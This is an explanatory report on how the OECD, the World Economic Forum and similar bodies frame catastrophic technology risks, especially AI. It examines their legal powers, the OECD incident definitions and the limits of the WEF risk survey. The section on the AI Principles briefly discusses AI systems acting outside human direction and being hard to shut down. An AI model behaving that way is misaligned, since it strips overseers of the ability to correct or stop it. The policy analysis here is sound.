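# Catastrophic technology risks in the work of the OECD, the World Economic Forum and similar bodies

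## The forums and the powers they have

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the World Economic Forum, the G7, the G20 and the United Nations all publish documents about technologies that could do harm on a very large scale. Most of this work is currently about artificial intelligence. Some of the same forums dealt earlier with nuclear power, industrial chemicals and biotechnology, and are now starting to address quantum technology. The OECD (2026) reported in June that ministers had welcomed a new Recommendation on quantum technology. Most of these documents are not binding, but a few are, and some of the non-binding ones have still changed what governments do. Knowing who belongs to each body, who funds it and what it can legally require helps to tell these documents apart.

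### Catastrophic, global, critical and systemic risk

A catastrophic risk is the possibility of an event that kills or severely harms very large numbers of people, or disables systems on which whole societies depend. A pandemic that began with an engineered virus could qualify. So could an AI system that did damage on that scale and that people could not bring back under control. The forums mostly use other terms, which cover different sets of risks.

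The World Economic Forum's category, "global risk", is the widest of them. The Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, an annual publication based on a survey, ranks pollution 9th and inflation 21st over a two-year horizon. A few years of high inflation can make people poorer and topple governments. The Forum counts this as a global risk, but it would not ordinarily be called catastrophic.

The OECD uses the term "critical risk" for national planning. Its *Recommendation of the Council on the Governance of Critical Risks* (2014) defines critical risks as the threats and hazards of greatest strategic significance, based on their likelihood and how much their disruption would matter to the nation. Examples include earthquakes, industrial accidents, terrorist attacks, pandemics and organised crime. A critical risk need not be catastrophic. Organised crime can weaken a country for decades, and ministries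 have to plan for it, but it may never cause a single event with an enormous death toll.

Because that definition includes likelihood, a national list can omit a very improbable disaster even if it would be worse than everything on the list. The definition also covers consequences in national terms, which makes it easy to neglect a danger that would fall mainly on other countries. Elsewhere in the same text, the OECD partly addresses both problems by urging governments to co-operate across borders and to prepare for crises nobody foresaw.

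Systemic risk is the risk that a failure in one part of a connected system spreads and disables the rest. The term describes how harm spreads, not how severe it is. A faulty software update that grounds airlines around the world for a day is a systemic failure but not a catastrophe. A great earthquake can be catastrophic without being systemic if it kills many people in one region while power, payments and food supplies continue everywhere else. Some dangers fit several terms at once. An OECD framework describes what it calls emerging critical risks as transboundary, highly uncertain and systemic.

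### The OECD

The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation based in Paris and established in 1961. It had 38 member countries in 2024, most of them rich democracies. China and India are not members, so an OECD act on AI places no duty on the Chinese government unless China chooses to accept it.

All OECD member governments contribute to its main budget, which was 229.9 million euros in 2024. They split part of it equally and divide the rest according to the size of their economies. In 2023, Australia's share was 3.3% and Austria's was 1.5%, according to the OECD. Programmes that only some members want have separate budgets, which totalled another 122.1 million euros in 2024. Non-members can take part in particular bodies for a fee. The OECD charges associates 20,500 euros to take part in its AI partnership and 7,400 euros to take part in the bodies that deal with the mutual acceptance of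 chemical safety data.

The OECD Council, where every member has a seat, can adopt two kinds of act. A Decision legally binds all members except those that abstain when it is adopted. A Recommendation is not legally binding, but it is a political commitment, and the governments adhering to it are expected to do their best to follow it. The OECD's guide to its legal instruments also describes international agreements negotiated within the organisation, of which the Anti-Bribery Convention of 1997 is the best known. Unlike a Decision, which the Council adopts for the whole membership, an agreement legally binds only the countries that choose to become parties, often including non-members.

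The Council works by consensus. A member can block an act by objecting to it, and if a member abstains, the act does not apply to that member. This probably steers binding Decisions toward subjects on which governments mostly agree, and there is some sign of that. One OECD list of acts includes Decisions on seed certification, fruit and vegetable standards and tractor testing, and new Recommendations on information integrity and public administration. The OECD AI Principles are also a Recommendation. The pattern has exceptions, and the important one is chemical safety testing.

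Around 180 OECD Recommendations are now in force, and the procedure for making them is slow and fairly open. From 13 January to 14 February 2026, the OECD (2026) took public comments on a revision of its critical-risks text, which it wanted to update to reflect COVID-19, supply-chain weaknesses, hybrid threats and the growing role of digital technology. After comments, such a draft goes to the Public Governance Committee for approval and then to the Council. Ministerial statements can carry much less weight. Finland chaired the OECD's annual ministerial meeting in June 2026 and was solely responsible for the OECD's *Statement of the Chair of the 2026 MCM* (2026), so the statement does not commit the other governments that took part.

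The OECD has no court to hear cases against its members and cannot fine them. It relies mainly on peer review, in which officials from some countries examine another country's laws and practice, question its government and publish what they find. Its working group on bribery uses peer review to monitor the 1997 anti-bribery convention. The OECD can also combine binding and non-binding texts. Its Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises are a voluntary code for companies, but a separate Decision requires the governments that have adopted the code to run offices that hear complaints under it.

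### The World Economic Forum

The World Economic Forum has little in common legally with the OECD, although ministers attend its meetings and its reports cover much the same subjects. It is a not-for-profit foundation, established in 1971 and based in Geneva, with more than 1,000 staff. Its stated role, in the World Economic Forum's *Our institutional framework* (2026), is to "facilitate shared understanding". According to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Agreement signed with the WEF* (2015), the Swiss government recognised the Forum as an "other international body" under its law on host organisations and confirmed its standing as a foundation. This recognition gives the Forum no power to make rules for anyone else.

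Most of the World Economic Forum's money comes from companies. In the year to June 2025 it took in 468.5 million Swiss francs, of which 286.7 million, or 61%, came from partnerships and memberships and 39.6 million from participation fees. Its total income was more than the OECD's combined budgets for 2024, which were 352 million euros. By 2026 the Forum had a record 973 partners, which its *Stakeholder metrics and disclosures* page describes as the world's leading companies and business leaders.

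The Forum's board has both business leaders and public officials. The trustees in the 2024–2025 annual report include the heads of BlackRock, Salesforce, AXA and Accenture, and of the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the World Trade Organization. On 4 December 2026 the board voted to offer its chair to Christine Lagarde, the outgoing president of the European Central Bank, according to The Straits Times' *Outgoing ECB head Christine Lagarde named World Economic Forum chief*. Salesforce sells AI products, so its chief executive's seat on the board is relevant when the Forum writes about the dangers of AI, though none of this proves that companies dictate what the Forum publishes.

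The World Economic Forum's influence comes mainly from its ability to bring important people together. Any rule that follows from a conversation in Davos is made by a government or standards body.

### The G7, the G20, the AI summits and the UN

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. No treaty created it, and it has no permanent secretariat. One member holds the presidency each year, hosts the meetings, bears most of their cost and largely sets the agenda, so a subject can be prominent at one summit and barely discussed at the next. The G20 works the same way, but its members are nineteen countries, including China, India and Brazil, plus the European Union and the African Union. Leaders' agreements in either group are political promises that each government may or may not carry out at home.

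Neither the G7 nor the G20 has a standing staff, so both rely on organisations that do, and much of what they issue is OECD work endorsed by more powerful governments. The G20's AI principles are based on the OECD's, according to the law firm White & Case's *AI Watch*. The OECD also collects the reports that companies file under the G7's Hiroshima code for AI developers.

The AI summits are looser still, with no charter and no fixed membership. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and others followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The host pays for most of each summit and decides whom to invite, usually a mixture of governments, companies and researchers. Governments that agree with the closing declaration sign it.

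Unlike these groups, the United Nations has a founding treaty, 193 member states, a permanent secretariat and a regular budget to which members must contribute, largely according to their capacity to pay. Every member state has a vote in the General Assembly, but the Assembly's resolutions on matters such as AI are only recommendations. The Security Council can bind all members when it acts against a threat to peace, but any of its five permanent members can veto such a measure. These include the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. For dangerous technologies, the UN has mattered more as a place where states negotiate treaties, which each state then decides whether to join.

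### A ladder from warning to treaty

The output of all these bodies can be ranked roughly on eight levels. The lowest is a warning. For example, the OECD warned that risks could widen as AI converges with neurotechnology, synthetic biology or quantum technology, but this did not oblige anyone to act. Outputs at higher levels are more specific or harder to ignore. At every level, publishing a text counts as a practical measure only if somebody acts differently because of it.

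| Step | What it is | What would count as a practical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A public statement that a danger exists | A ministry or company changes a plan or a budget in response |
| Shared definition | One agreed meaning for a term such as "AI incident" | Agencies in several countries record cases the same way and can compare them |
| Principle | A general aim, such as safety or accountability | A regulator or company turns it into a procedure that staff must follow |
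| Voluntary code | Specific conduct that companies promise | Companies start doing something they did not do before, such as testing for a dangerous ability before release |
| Public reporting | Regular disclosure of conduct or accidents | Outsiders can check the reports, and somebody acts on the bad ones |
| Technical standard | A detailed method for building or testing | Buyers, insurers or regulators turn away products that fail |
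| Domestic law | Legal duties within one country | An authority with staff and money inspects and imposes penalties |
| Treaty | Legal duties between states | States change their laws, admit inspectors or give up an activity |

Lawyers call principles, codes and declarations soft law, meaning that they state expected conduct without legal force. Governments do not have to follow a fixed sequence from warnings to binding law. A country can legislate without a treaty, and many warnings lead to no action.

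A legally binding agreement does not always have more effect than a non-binding one. The Soviet Union ratified the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, which provided for no inspectors, and still ran a vast secret programme to make them. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering, and its secretariat is at the OECD's headquarters. Its recommendations are not a treaty, but they have an effect mainly because countries are checked and face consequences if they fail. Assessors from other countries check how each government applies the recommendations, and the task force publishes lists of countries whose controls fall short. Banks grow wary of business with those countries, and governments have rewritten their laws to get off the lists.

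Governments will also accept more precise wording in a non-binding text, because no court will hold them to it. They don't have to wait for parliaments to ratify the text either. Legislatures can then copy the wording into statutes, and ministries can copy it into their purchasing contracts.

The OECD's 2014 Recommendation on critical risks is probably a more typical case than money laundering, and its results are mixed. The OECD's *Tracking Progress in the Governance of Critical Risks* reports that governments had used it to design national strategies, and that several had used it to review legislation or reorganise institutions. It also credits the Recommendation with encouraging national risk assessments. But it found less research into how critical risks interact, despite a specific call for more, and fewer reviews after disasters, even though disasters were more frequent. The positive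 findings may overstate the Recommendation's influence, because the OECD was assessing its own text and a ministry that cited it might have reorganised anyway. A binding instrument would not necessarily have produced more consistent results. *Enhancing Brazil´s environmental regulatory effectiveness* (2023), from the Brazilian policy institute Instituto Talanoa, says that the effectiveness of OECD legal instruments varies greatly among members.

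Soft law may do worse on catastrophic risks than on money laundering, where assessors have a steady supply of cases to examine. A government that neglects the risk of a once-in-a-century disaster will usually look no worse than its neighbours for decades, so other governments have little evidence with which to press it to improve. A voluntary code also does not cover companies that decline to sign, and for some technologies one such company could be enough to cause a disaster.

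The OECD uses economic reasoning even in its texts on disaster planning. The 2014 Recommendation opens with the claim that good risk governance helps a country gain or keep "national competitive advantage", and it advises governments to use cost-benefit analysis and to estimate possible disaster losses in the national budget. This may help a finance minister justify spending on prevention, but it may also give more weight to losses that are easy to price.

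Three questions apply to any declaration, survey, forecast or law in this field. How does it describe the risk, and does it mean catastrophe or something milder? Does it use economics as a reason to act, a way of measuring loss or an argument for waiting? What did a government, company or laboratory do because of it?

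## How official documents describe the risk, and who shapes them

Many people work on an official text about risk before publication. The final wording is fairly good evidence of what they worried about and could agree on, but it does not show whether the text had any effect. The OECD's texts are the most useful to follow over time, because the organisation has written about very large risks for more than twenty years and added AI to that work late.

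### OECD texts on large disasters, 2003 to 2026

The OECD's *Emerging Risks in the 21st Century* (2003) came out of a project from 2000 to 2002, when governments were dealing with mad cow disease and the attacks of 11 September 2001. It covers natural disasters, technological accidents, infectious diseases, food safety and terrorism. It calls these risks systemic because they threaten systems that society depends on, such as health care, transport and water. This definition is looser than the usual one, since a flood that wrecked one city's hospitals would qualify even if the damage spread no further.

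The report included a full case study of nuclear accidents and also discussed chemical production, genetically modified food, computer viruses and the transplanting of animal organs into people. AI was not among the case studies. According to the report's statistics, recorded technological disasters, such as explosions and transport accidents, killed about 8,000 people a year on average in the 1990s, compared with about 79,000 for natural disasters and around 13 million for infectious diseases.

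Even so, the authors wrote about new technology with some alarm. They warned that "the need to conquer markets" could push aside careful thought about consequences. They raised the argument that biotechnology could do irreversible damage before anyone understood the danger. They also had a reason not to rely too heavily on the statistics, since past experience can mislead when underlying conditions are changing.

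In 2011 the OECD followed with *Future Global Shocks*. NZ Herald listed its five shocks as pandemics, cyber attacks, financial crises, socio-economic unrest and geomagnetic storms, which are solar disturbances that can knock out power grids and satellites. In a press release reposted by Finyear, the OECD attributed the growing danger to how closely connected the world economy had become and how fast people, goods and data moved through it. It gave the example of SARS, which travellers caught in Hong Kong and took home by plane.

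Of the five, only the cyber attack is a danger people create with technology. The Fukushima accident happened the same year, but nuclear power is missing, probably because most of the work on the report was done by then. In the 2003 report a new invention could itself cause a disaster, but by 2011 technology appeared mainly as the network through which trouble spreads.

The OECD's 2014 Recommendation on critical risks cites both reports in its preamble. The only plainly technological example in its definition of critical risks is industrial accidents. Elsewhere, technology appears mostly as infrastructure to protect, such as power grids and telecommunications, or as equipment for early warning.

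Emergency planners learn mostly from past emergencies, which probably helps explain why AI was slow to appear. When the OECD later reviewed progress on the Recommendation, it listed recent crises of national significance, other than COVID-19, in 28 countries. Most were storms, floods, wildfires, earthquakes and terrorist attacks. Only two involved digital technology, both of them ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's computers and demand payment. One hit 27 public institutions in Costa Rica, and the other led the operator of the Colonial fuel pipeline in the United States to shut it down.

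The same review does cite AI as an example of a technology whose potential risks governments may struggle to manage while also pursuing competitiveness and national security. In its notice for the 2026 draft revision, the OECD went slightly further and listed technological developments as a source of critical risk, alongside natural hazards and human action. The OECD's *Framework on Management of Emerging Critical Risks* gives governments a procedure for highly uncertain dangers. Officials assess the risk, share information, rate their own preparedness and run exercises to check whether the gaps they suspect are real. They then add the new risk to their ordinary planning.

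### What the AI Principles say about safety and shutdown

The OECD's Public Governance Committee proposed the Recommendation on critical risks, and its Digital Policy Committee proposed the one on AI. This may be why the two Recommendations share so little vocabulary.

The AI Principles form the core of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The Council changed the Recommendation's definition of an AI system in November 2023, partly to make clear that the definition covered generative AI, and revised the wider text on 3 May 2024. It had made no further revision by September 2026. The committee's next report on the Recommendation is due within five years of the 2024 revision, so it could come as late as 2029.

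Under the principle on safety, AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety and/or security risks" in normal use, foreseeable misuse or other adverse conditions. A sentence added in 2024 calls for mechanisms to ensure that a system that risks causing undue harm or shows undesired behaviour can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed". In a background note to the same text, the OECD explains that this should happen "by human interaction". The principle does not specify who or what does the overriding, though another principle calls for "human agency and oversight".

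Words such as "unreasonable", "undue" and "as appropriate" make it easier for dozens of governments to agree, but they also let a developer easily argue that its own system passes, and the Recommendation does not say who decides whether it does.

The larger gap on catastrophic risk is that the preamble does not mention mass casualties, and the word "catastrophe" appears nowhere in the Recommendation. The preamble does mention economic shifts, competition, jobs, inequality, democracy, human rights, privacy and digital security. The 2024 sentence describes a remedy for loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily regain it. But the remedy works only if somebody notices the behaviour in time and the shutdown mechanism still functions. The OECD has separately published a list of ten future AI risks, but it is not part of the Principles.

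### Incidents, disasters and hazards

The OECD's most exact language about harm from AI comes from two of its staff, Perset and Aranda (2024). Their paper, *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, drew on a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal texts and proposed five terms, which they called preliminary.

| Term | Has harm happened? | What it takes to qualify |
|---|---|---|
| AI incident | Yes | Harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of human, labour or intellectual property rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment |
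| Serious AI incident | Yes | A death or serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, or a serious form of the other harms |
| AI disaster | Yes | A serious AI incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources |
| AI hazard | Not yet | An event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an AI incident |
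| Serious AI hazard | Not yet | An event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident or an AI disaster |

A laboratory might test a new model and find that it can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. If the laboratory does not release the model and nobody is harmed, no AI incident has occurred. The finding still fits the definition of a hazard, which covers circumstances in a system's development as well as its use. The hazard is serious because the plausible harm includes deaths.

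How well it fits depends on the word "plausibly", and Perset and Aranda set no threshold for it. If the laboratory deletes the model that afternoon, it can reasonably say that the model no longer offers a plausible path to harm, but such a path is easy to see when the model sits on a badly protected server.

The scale also doesn't separate catastrophic risks from other serious ones. It has three grades for harm that has happened but only two for harm that might, so "serious hazard" covers everything from one plausible death to the breakdown of a society. A medical chatbot that could plausibly kill one patient gets the same label as a model that could plausibly help start a pandemic. An official reviewing hazard reports would need another way to tell them apart.

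Counting incidents has a related problem. Perset and Aranda note that training a model on proprietary material could infringe copyright, which would make it an incident before anyone used the model. That is consistent, because someone's rights would already have been violated. But a yearly total of incidents would include the copyright case and leave out the virus model.

The definitions cover a harm, such as an outage that halts hospitals, only if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly led to it. In Costa Rica, a second wave of ransomware attacks targeted the social security fund, which runs the country's public hospitals. Unless an AI system played a part in that attack, it falls outside all five terms, no matter how many patients it affected. If an AI coding tool had written a faulty update that caused an outage, the definitions would probably cover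 it because they include indirect harm.

If an AI system that assigns beds and operating theatres failed across a whole region for a day, the failure would be an AI incident, because hospitals count as critical infrastructure in most countries. The infrastructure test for a serious incident requires a disruption that is irreversible as well as serious. This failure would not meet that test if engineers fully repaired the system, even if surgeons had to cancel hundreds of operations. However, a single death or serious harm to patients' health from the delay would be enough to make the incident serious.

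Whether the failure is also an AI disaster depends on where it happens. A large city might cope by sending patients to hospitals that use other software, while an island with one hospital might need outside help. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths, and Perset and Aranda say a disaster can be localised. An "AI disaster" in the OECD's sense can therefore be far smaller than a catastrophe.

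Perset and Aranda left each jurisdiction free to decide what counts as serious. This probably made agreement easier, but two countries could classify the same event differently, which weakens the case for shared terms. The OECD wanted the definitions for its AI incidents monitor and a common reporting framework, and it matched "serious AI incident" to wording then proposed for the EU's AI Act.

### Risk alongside growth and trust

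OECD texts usually mention the dangers of AI alongside its benefits. The OECD writes of "tremendous opportunities but also risks" on its topic page. The preamble to the AI Recommendation puts welfare, innovation and productivity before the possible harms. It calls for a policy environment that "preserves economic incentives to innovate".

According to the preamble, trustworthiness is a key factor in how widely people adopt AI systems, and it should become "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". The reasoning is that people avoid products they distrust, so safer AI will spread faster and bring more growth. This is plausible for faults that customers notice, such as wrong answers or leaked data. It is much less plausible for tail risk, the small chance of a loss far larger than the typical one, because a product can satisfy its customers for years and still pose such a risk to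 people who never used it.

The OECD's older work on disasters warns that competition and the pursuit of efficiency can increase risk. The 2003 report accepted that safety helps a company compete in the long run. But companies pay for safety now and benefit later, so stronger competition can lead them to cut their safety budgets. The report made a similar point about backup systems, which look wasteful to anyone trying to run an efficient operation. The OECD's review of the critical-risks Recommendation linked the rise in global shocks to features of modern economies that were supposed to raise efficiency and productivity. The AI Principles contain no comparable warning that the race for growth could create the danger.

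This emphasis could have arisen without companies asking for it. The OECD's 1960 founding convention commits it to promoting the highest sustainable economic growth, so its staff would probably write about growth whoever was advising them. Governments want growth too. In the Finnish chair's statement from the June 2026 ministerial meeting, which the OECD circulated, the paragraph calling for a "safe, secure, trustworthy and human-centred" approach to AI also calls for data to flow across borders. The next paragraph discusses the risk of technology leakage.

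World Economic Forum texts also pair AI's benefits with its risks, but in more commercial language. The summary of the Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* focuses on how organisations can "reap the benefits of AI adoption" while reducing the security risks that come with it. Goldstuck (2026), in *AI climbs the WEF risk ladder as trust erodes*, found it "a little startling" that the Forum's latest risk report tied benefit to danger, given the usual emphasis on opportunity at Davos. But a June 2025 article from the Forum had already presented good AI governance as a way to keep investors' confidence and global customers. It also said, in sharper language than anything in the AI Principles, that ad hoc arrangements resting on "corporate altruism" were not enough.

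### A Forum report on AI and security

In September 2026 the Forum published a report on conflict, AI and global security that was mainly concerned with who controls the technology, whereas the OECD's AI Principles concern the conduct of whoever builds or runs a system. "States are not the custodians of these advanced technologies", the Forum wrote, although they often try to control them (quoted in Open Magazine's *AI and Geopolitical Conflicts Are Rewriting Global Security Rules, Warns WEF*, 2026). A handful of companies own the leading models, the data centres and the computing power. Its example was the AI developer Anthropic, which had to suspend access to its Fable and Mythos models because of US export controls and later restored it.

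The report is also more specific than the OECD's Principles about why AI is hard to police. A model that helps defend a network can also help attack one, and its abilities may become clear only after someone has evaluated or deployed it. When an AI-driven attack or an autonomous agent causes harm across a border, investigators may not be able to tell who was responsible, which weakens deterrence because governments do not know whom to punish. This account deals with conflict between states, criminals and companies, and is less useful for understanding accidents.

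As a remedy, the Forum proposed "more institutionalized partnerships" between governments and business. According to The Tribune's *Geopolitical conflicts, AI reshape global security; need “institutionalised” public-private cooperation*, these would include joint planning, common standards, crisis communication and clear accountability. They would give companies a permanent place in security planning, even though the report begins with the power of a few companies. The Forum acknowledged that closer ties could create new dependencies and vulnerabilities, and that a company's global commercial interests could clash with national security. The recommendations in that account do not include compulsory licensing or legal liability for developers.

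The companies' own proposals from the same month show a similar pattern. Microsoft, OpenAI, Alphabet, Anthropic and Amazon signed a joint letter warning that AI-driven hacking would become more widespread and sophisticated within months. The World Economic Forum's *Tech giants call for collective cyber defence action, and other cybersecurity news* (2026) reports that one of the letter's three principles was to give more defenders AI with cyber abilities. Several of the signatories sell such AI, though their warning may well be right. The Forum's round-up also covered a call from members of Britain's House of Lords for a government "kill switch" for AI, which would be less profitable for the companies.

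### Who takes part in the drafting

Business and trade unions formally advise the OECD through Business at OECD (BIAC) and the Trade Union Advisory Committee. Both bodies can comment on drafts, but only governments decide. For the AI Principles, the OECD convened more than 50 experts from government, industry, civil society, unions, universities and the technical community, who met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The Digital Policy Committee then developed the draft Recommendation from their work, and the Council adopted it in May 2019.

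The lists of participants give some idea of how much room companies had to influence the work. The steering group for the 2003 report had members from 19 government departments and agencies, seven corporations and three international organisations. Zurich Financial Services, an insurer, sent three people. ING Bank, the Mexican cement company CEMEX and the tobacco company Philip Morris each sent one. The list includes no trade union, consumer group or environmental organisation. Philip Morris's presence looks odd in a study of threats to life and health, although smoking was probably outside the scope of the project, which dealt with sudden damage to vital systems.

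The consultancy Oliver Wyman states that the OECD developed its 2011 report, *Future Global Shocks*, with the sponsorship of the firm's Global Risk Center. The firm sells advice on managing risk, so it benefits when executives take global shocks seriously. Insurers benefit too, and the 2003 report quoted the reinsurer Munich Re on the possibility that a natural catastrophe could bring down the economy of a whole country. In these cases the commercial interest would have pushed toward more alarm, although business influence is often assumed to make texts milder.

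The 2024 paper on incidents had a different mix of contributors. The four co-chairs of its expert group came from the European Commission, the White House science office, the US standards institute NIST and the Jozef Stefan Institute, a Slovenian research institute. The acknowledgements list 43 people associated with the group, of whom roughly eight worked for companies, including IBM, IKEA and GitHub. They separately list two representatives of business, two of trade unions and one of civil society. These names suggest that industry did not write the paper for itself, but they don't show whose comments changed the definitions.

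Companies are much more central to the Forum's work. According to the World Economic Forum's *Annual Report 2025–2026*, more than 120 chief executives, ministers and other senior figures took part in over 15 sessions on the future of the economy. The sessions produced three "cross-industry-led" white papers, including one on geopolitics and technology in 2030. That paper then informed a discussion in Davos among more than 60 chief executives and policy-makers. Executives can therefore help to write a paper and later discuss it with ministers as a Forum publication. In the report's preface, the Forum says that the private sector will increasingly need to take "an activist role", developing solutions alongside governments.

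Two outside researchers, Christina Garsten and Adrienne Sörbom, did ethnographic fieldwork on the World Economic Forum for their book *Discreet Power* (2018). They argue that an organisation with no formal authority gains influence by shaping ideas and drawing in people who do have authority. Fieldwork of this kind is good at showing how a subject gets onto an agenda and who gets invited to discuss it, but it is much harder to trace a particular law, or even a sentence, back to a conversation.

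Critics call the result capture, meaning that texts which should restrain an industry come to serve it. The case is stronger for the Forum than for the OECD, because of how the two are funded and because governments also approve the OECD's wording. The usual reply is that developers know things nobody else does. A ministry cannot write a sensible rule about dangerous abilities if only the laboratory has tested for them. This is a good reason to require laboratories to share their test results, but not to let them help word the rule. By contrast, the 2024 incidents paper lists 43 names, none of them from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the expert group may have been fairly independent of the leading developers but also have lacked some of their knowledge.

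Similar wording is weak evidence of whether industry shaped an OECD document. Business at OECD's paper on AI governance asks for rules that are "risk-based, proportionate and interoperable", and the OECD's Recommendation also favours interoperable and flexible policy. But the business paper explicitly builds on the 2024 Recommendation, so industry may have borrowed the OECD's language.

Drafts and comments would be better evidence. The OECD treats the comments it received on the revision of the critical-risks Recommendation as public and may publish them with the sender's name and organisation. If it does, researchers can compare what each company, union and charity asked for with the text the Council adopts.

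## What the World Economic Forum's survey of leaders measures

The World Economic Forum's best-known work on risk depends on a perception survey, which records what respondents believe about a risk but doesn't measure the risk itself. The rankings in its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) come from such a survey, and readers can easily mistake them for findings about the world.

### How the survey works

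Between 12 August and 22 September 2025, the World Economic Forum surveyed people in its network of companies, universities, governments, international organisations and civil society groups. It received 1,564 responses and used 1,302. A response had to take at least two minutes and answer at least one question that was not about the respondent's background. The Forum also used browser cookies and IP addresses to filter out duplicates.

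That is a low bar, because a full set of severity ratings requires 66 scores, two for each of 33 risks, and someone who gave them all in two minutes would spend less than two seconds on each. Most people presumably took longer, but many skipped parts. Only 1,105 respondents scored the severity of any risk, and 934 answered the question about what each risk might trigger.

Of the respondents, 38% came from business, 24% from academia, 13% from civil society, and 10% each from governments and international organisations. All answers carry equal weight. The Forum does not publish how many people it invited, so outsiders cannot calculate the response rate or tell whether more worried people were more likely to reply.

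The Forum defines a global risk as a possible event or condition that would harm "a significant proportion of global GDP, population or natural resources". This includes slow-moving problems such as inequality, because conditions count as well as events, and purely economic ones such as inflation, because harm to GDP alone is enough.

Respondents answered different questions for different periods:

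- For 2026, they chose the one risk most likely to cause a material crisis on a global scale, and the Forum counted the votes.
- For the next two years and the next ten, they scored the "likely impact (severity)" of each risk from 1 (low) to 7 (high), considering its effects on people, the economy or environmental resources worldwide. The Forum averaged the scores and ranked the averages.

AI appears on the list as "adverse outcomes of AI technologies", which the Forum defines as any negative consequences of advances in AI, intended or not, for individuals, businesses, ecosystems or economies. This definition covers both a copywriter losing work to a chatbot and people losing control of AI, and readers cannot tell from the score which of these a respondent had in mind.

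The entries also overlap. If a terrorist used an AI model to design a virus, the outbreak could count as an adverse outcome of AI, an adverse outcome of "frontier technologies" (which include biotechnology), a biological weapon or an infectious disease (which the survey defines to include man-made pathogens). A respondent who feared this could give all four entries a high severity score, but could pick only one of them in the question about 2026, which allows a single choice.

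### Where AI ranks

| Risk | 2026 (share of votes) | Next two years | Next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and disinformation | 5th (7%) | 2nd | 4th |
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 8th (4%) | 30th | 5th |
| Cyber insecurity | 9th (3%) | 6th | 8th |
| Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards | 22nd (1%) | 28th | 20th |
| Infectious diseases | 26th (1%) | 27th | 22nd |
| Adverse outcomes of frontier technologies | 30th (under 1%) | 33rd | 25th |

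AI ranked 8th for 2026 because about 50 respondents, or 4%, named it as their top candidate for a crisis that year. This share can't be read as the probability of an AI crisis, because respondents gave no probabilities. AI ranked only 30th over two years, but that ranking uses average scores rather than first choices. A small group that is very worried about AI can raise its rank among first choices while barely changing its average score.

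The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents either see the dangers of AI as fairly distant or count them under more current risks, such as armed conflict and misinformation. The second explanation is plausible, because much of the present worry about misinformation is about AI-generated text and video.

AI ranked 30th among risks for the next two years and fifth among risks for the next ten. The same people scored it for both periods, in the same six weeks of 2025. Some readers have mistaken the difference for a change over time. The Nightly's *Tariffs and AI's downside pose top global risks for business*, for example, says AI went from 30th among short-term risks "as of last year" to fifth among long-term risks in the latest rankings. The World Economic Forum made the mistake easier by describing AI in its press release as "climbing from 30th", although the same sentence names both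 periods.

The change from the previous year's ten-year list was only one place, from 6th to 5th, which is weak evidence of growing concern. The survey for the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025) had only 909 responses, so the later result could partly reflect a different mix of respondents. The Forum also sometimes changes the list of risks. In 2024 it added online harms, split inequality from lack of economic opportunity, and merged terrorism into armed conflict.

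Biodiversity loss rose almost as far as AI between the two-year and ten-year rankings. It went from 26th to 2nd, one place less than AI's rise, and its average score worsened more than that of any other risk. Respondents expected every risk on the list to be more severe over ten years than over two, except geoeconomic confrontation (the use of tariffs, sanctions and similar tools against rivals).

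In a separate survey, the Forum asked more than 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies to pick the five biggest threats to their own country over the next two years. Executives in Viet Nam put AI first, and those in the United States put it fourth, behind an economic downturn, declining health and misinformation. AI did not make the British top five. Over the same two-year horizon, then, AI can rank 30th or near the top, depending on who answers and whether the question is about the world or one country.

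### What an average leaves out

Suppose 100 people rate two risks. All of them give risk A a 4, so its mean is 4.0. For risk B, 80 people give a 3 and 20 give a 7, so its mean is 3.8. Risk B ranks below risk A even though a fifth of the respondents gave it the highest score available. If the Forum ranked risks by the number of sevens, B would come first. The mean would be 3.8 whether those 20 people were alarmists or the only respondents who work on the subject.

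The real scores follow a similar pattern. AI's mean score for the two-year horizon was 3.50, but roughly one respondent in ten gave it a 6 or a 7. For the ten-year horizon, its mean was 5.28, and about half gave it a 6 or a 7. The Forum publishes these distributions for the risks it discusses in depth, but a ranking doesn't include them.

Ranks also exaggerate small differences. In the ranking for the next ten years, geoeconomic confrontation came 19th with a mean score of 4.57 and frontier technologies came 25th with 4.30, a difference of about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

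The scale also cannot show that one risk is a thousand times worse than another, because scores stop at 7. A respondent who thinks a risk could end civilisation can give it a 7, and so can a respondent who thinks another risk could cause a bad decade for the world economy.

The bigger problem is that the survey does not ask separately how likely each risk is. "Likely impact" could mean the damage if the event happens, or the damage after allowing for the chance that it won't. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% might reasonably answer 7 on the first reading and 2 on the second. Economists usually multiply the size of a loss by its probability, but the Forum doesn't tell respondents whether to do that.

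Some evidence suggests that many respondents do mark down unlikely events. In the ranking for the next two years, online harms such as cyberbullying and harassment came 12th, while biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards came 28th. Hardly anyone can believe that cyberbullying would do more damage than a nuclear war, so respondents presumably scored the weapons low because they did not expect anyone to use them by 2028.

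The Forum used to ask about likelihood and impact separately, which was more informative for catastrophic risks. For the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2020* (2020), respondents scored each on a scale of 1 to 5, and the top impact score was labelled "catastrophic". Weapons of mass destruction ranked second by impact but outside the top ten by likelihood, so respondents thought the risk unlikely but very severe. The 2026 category is somewhat wider, since it includes accidents at laboratories and power plants, but it ranks in the lower half of both severity lists.

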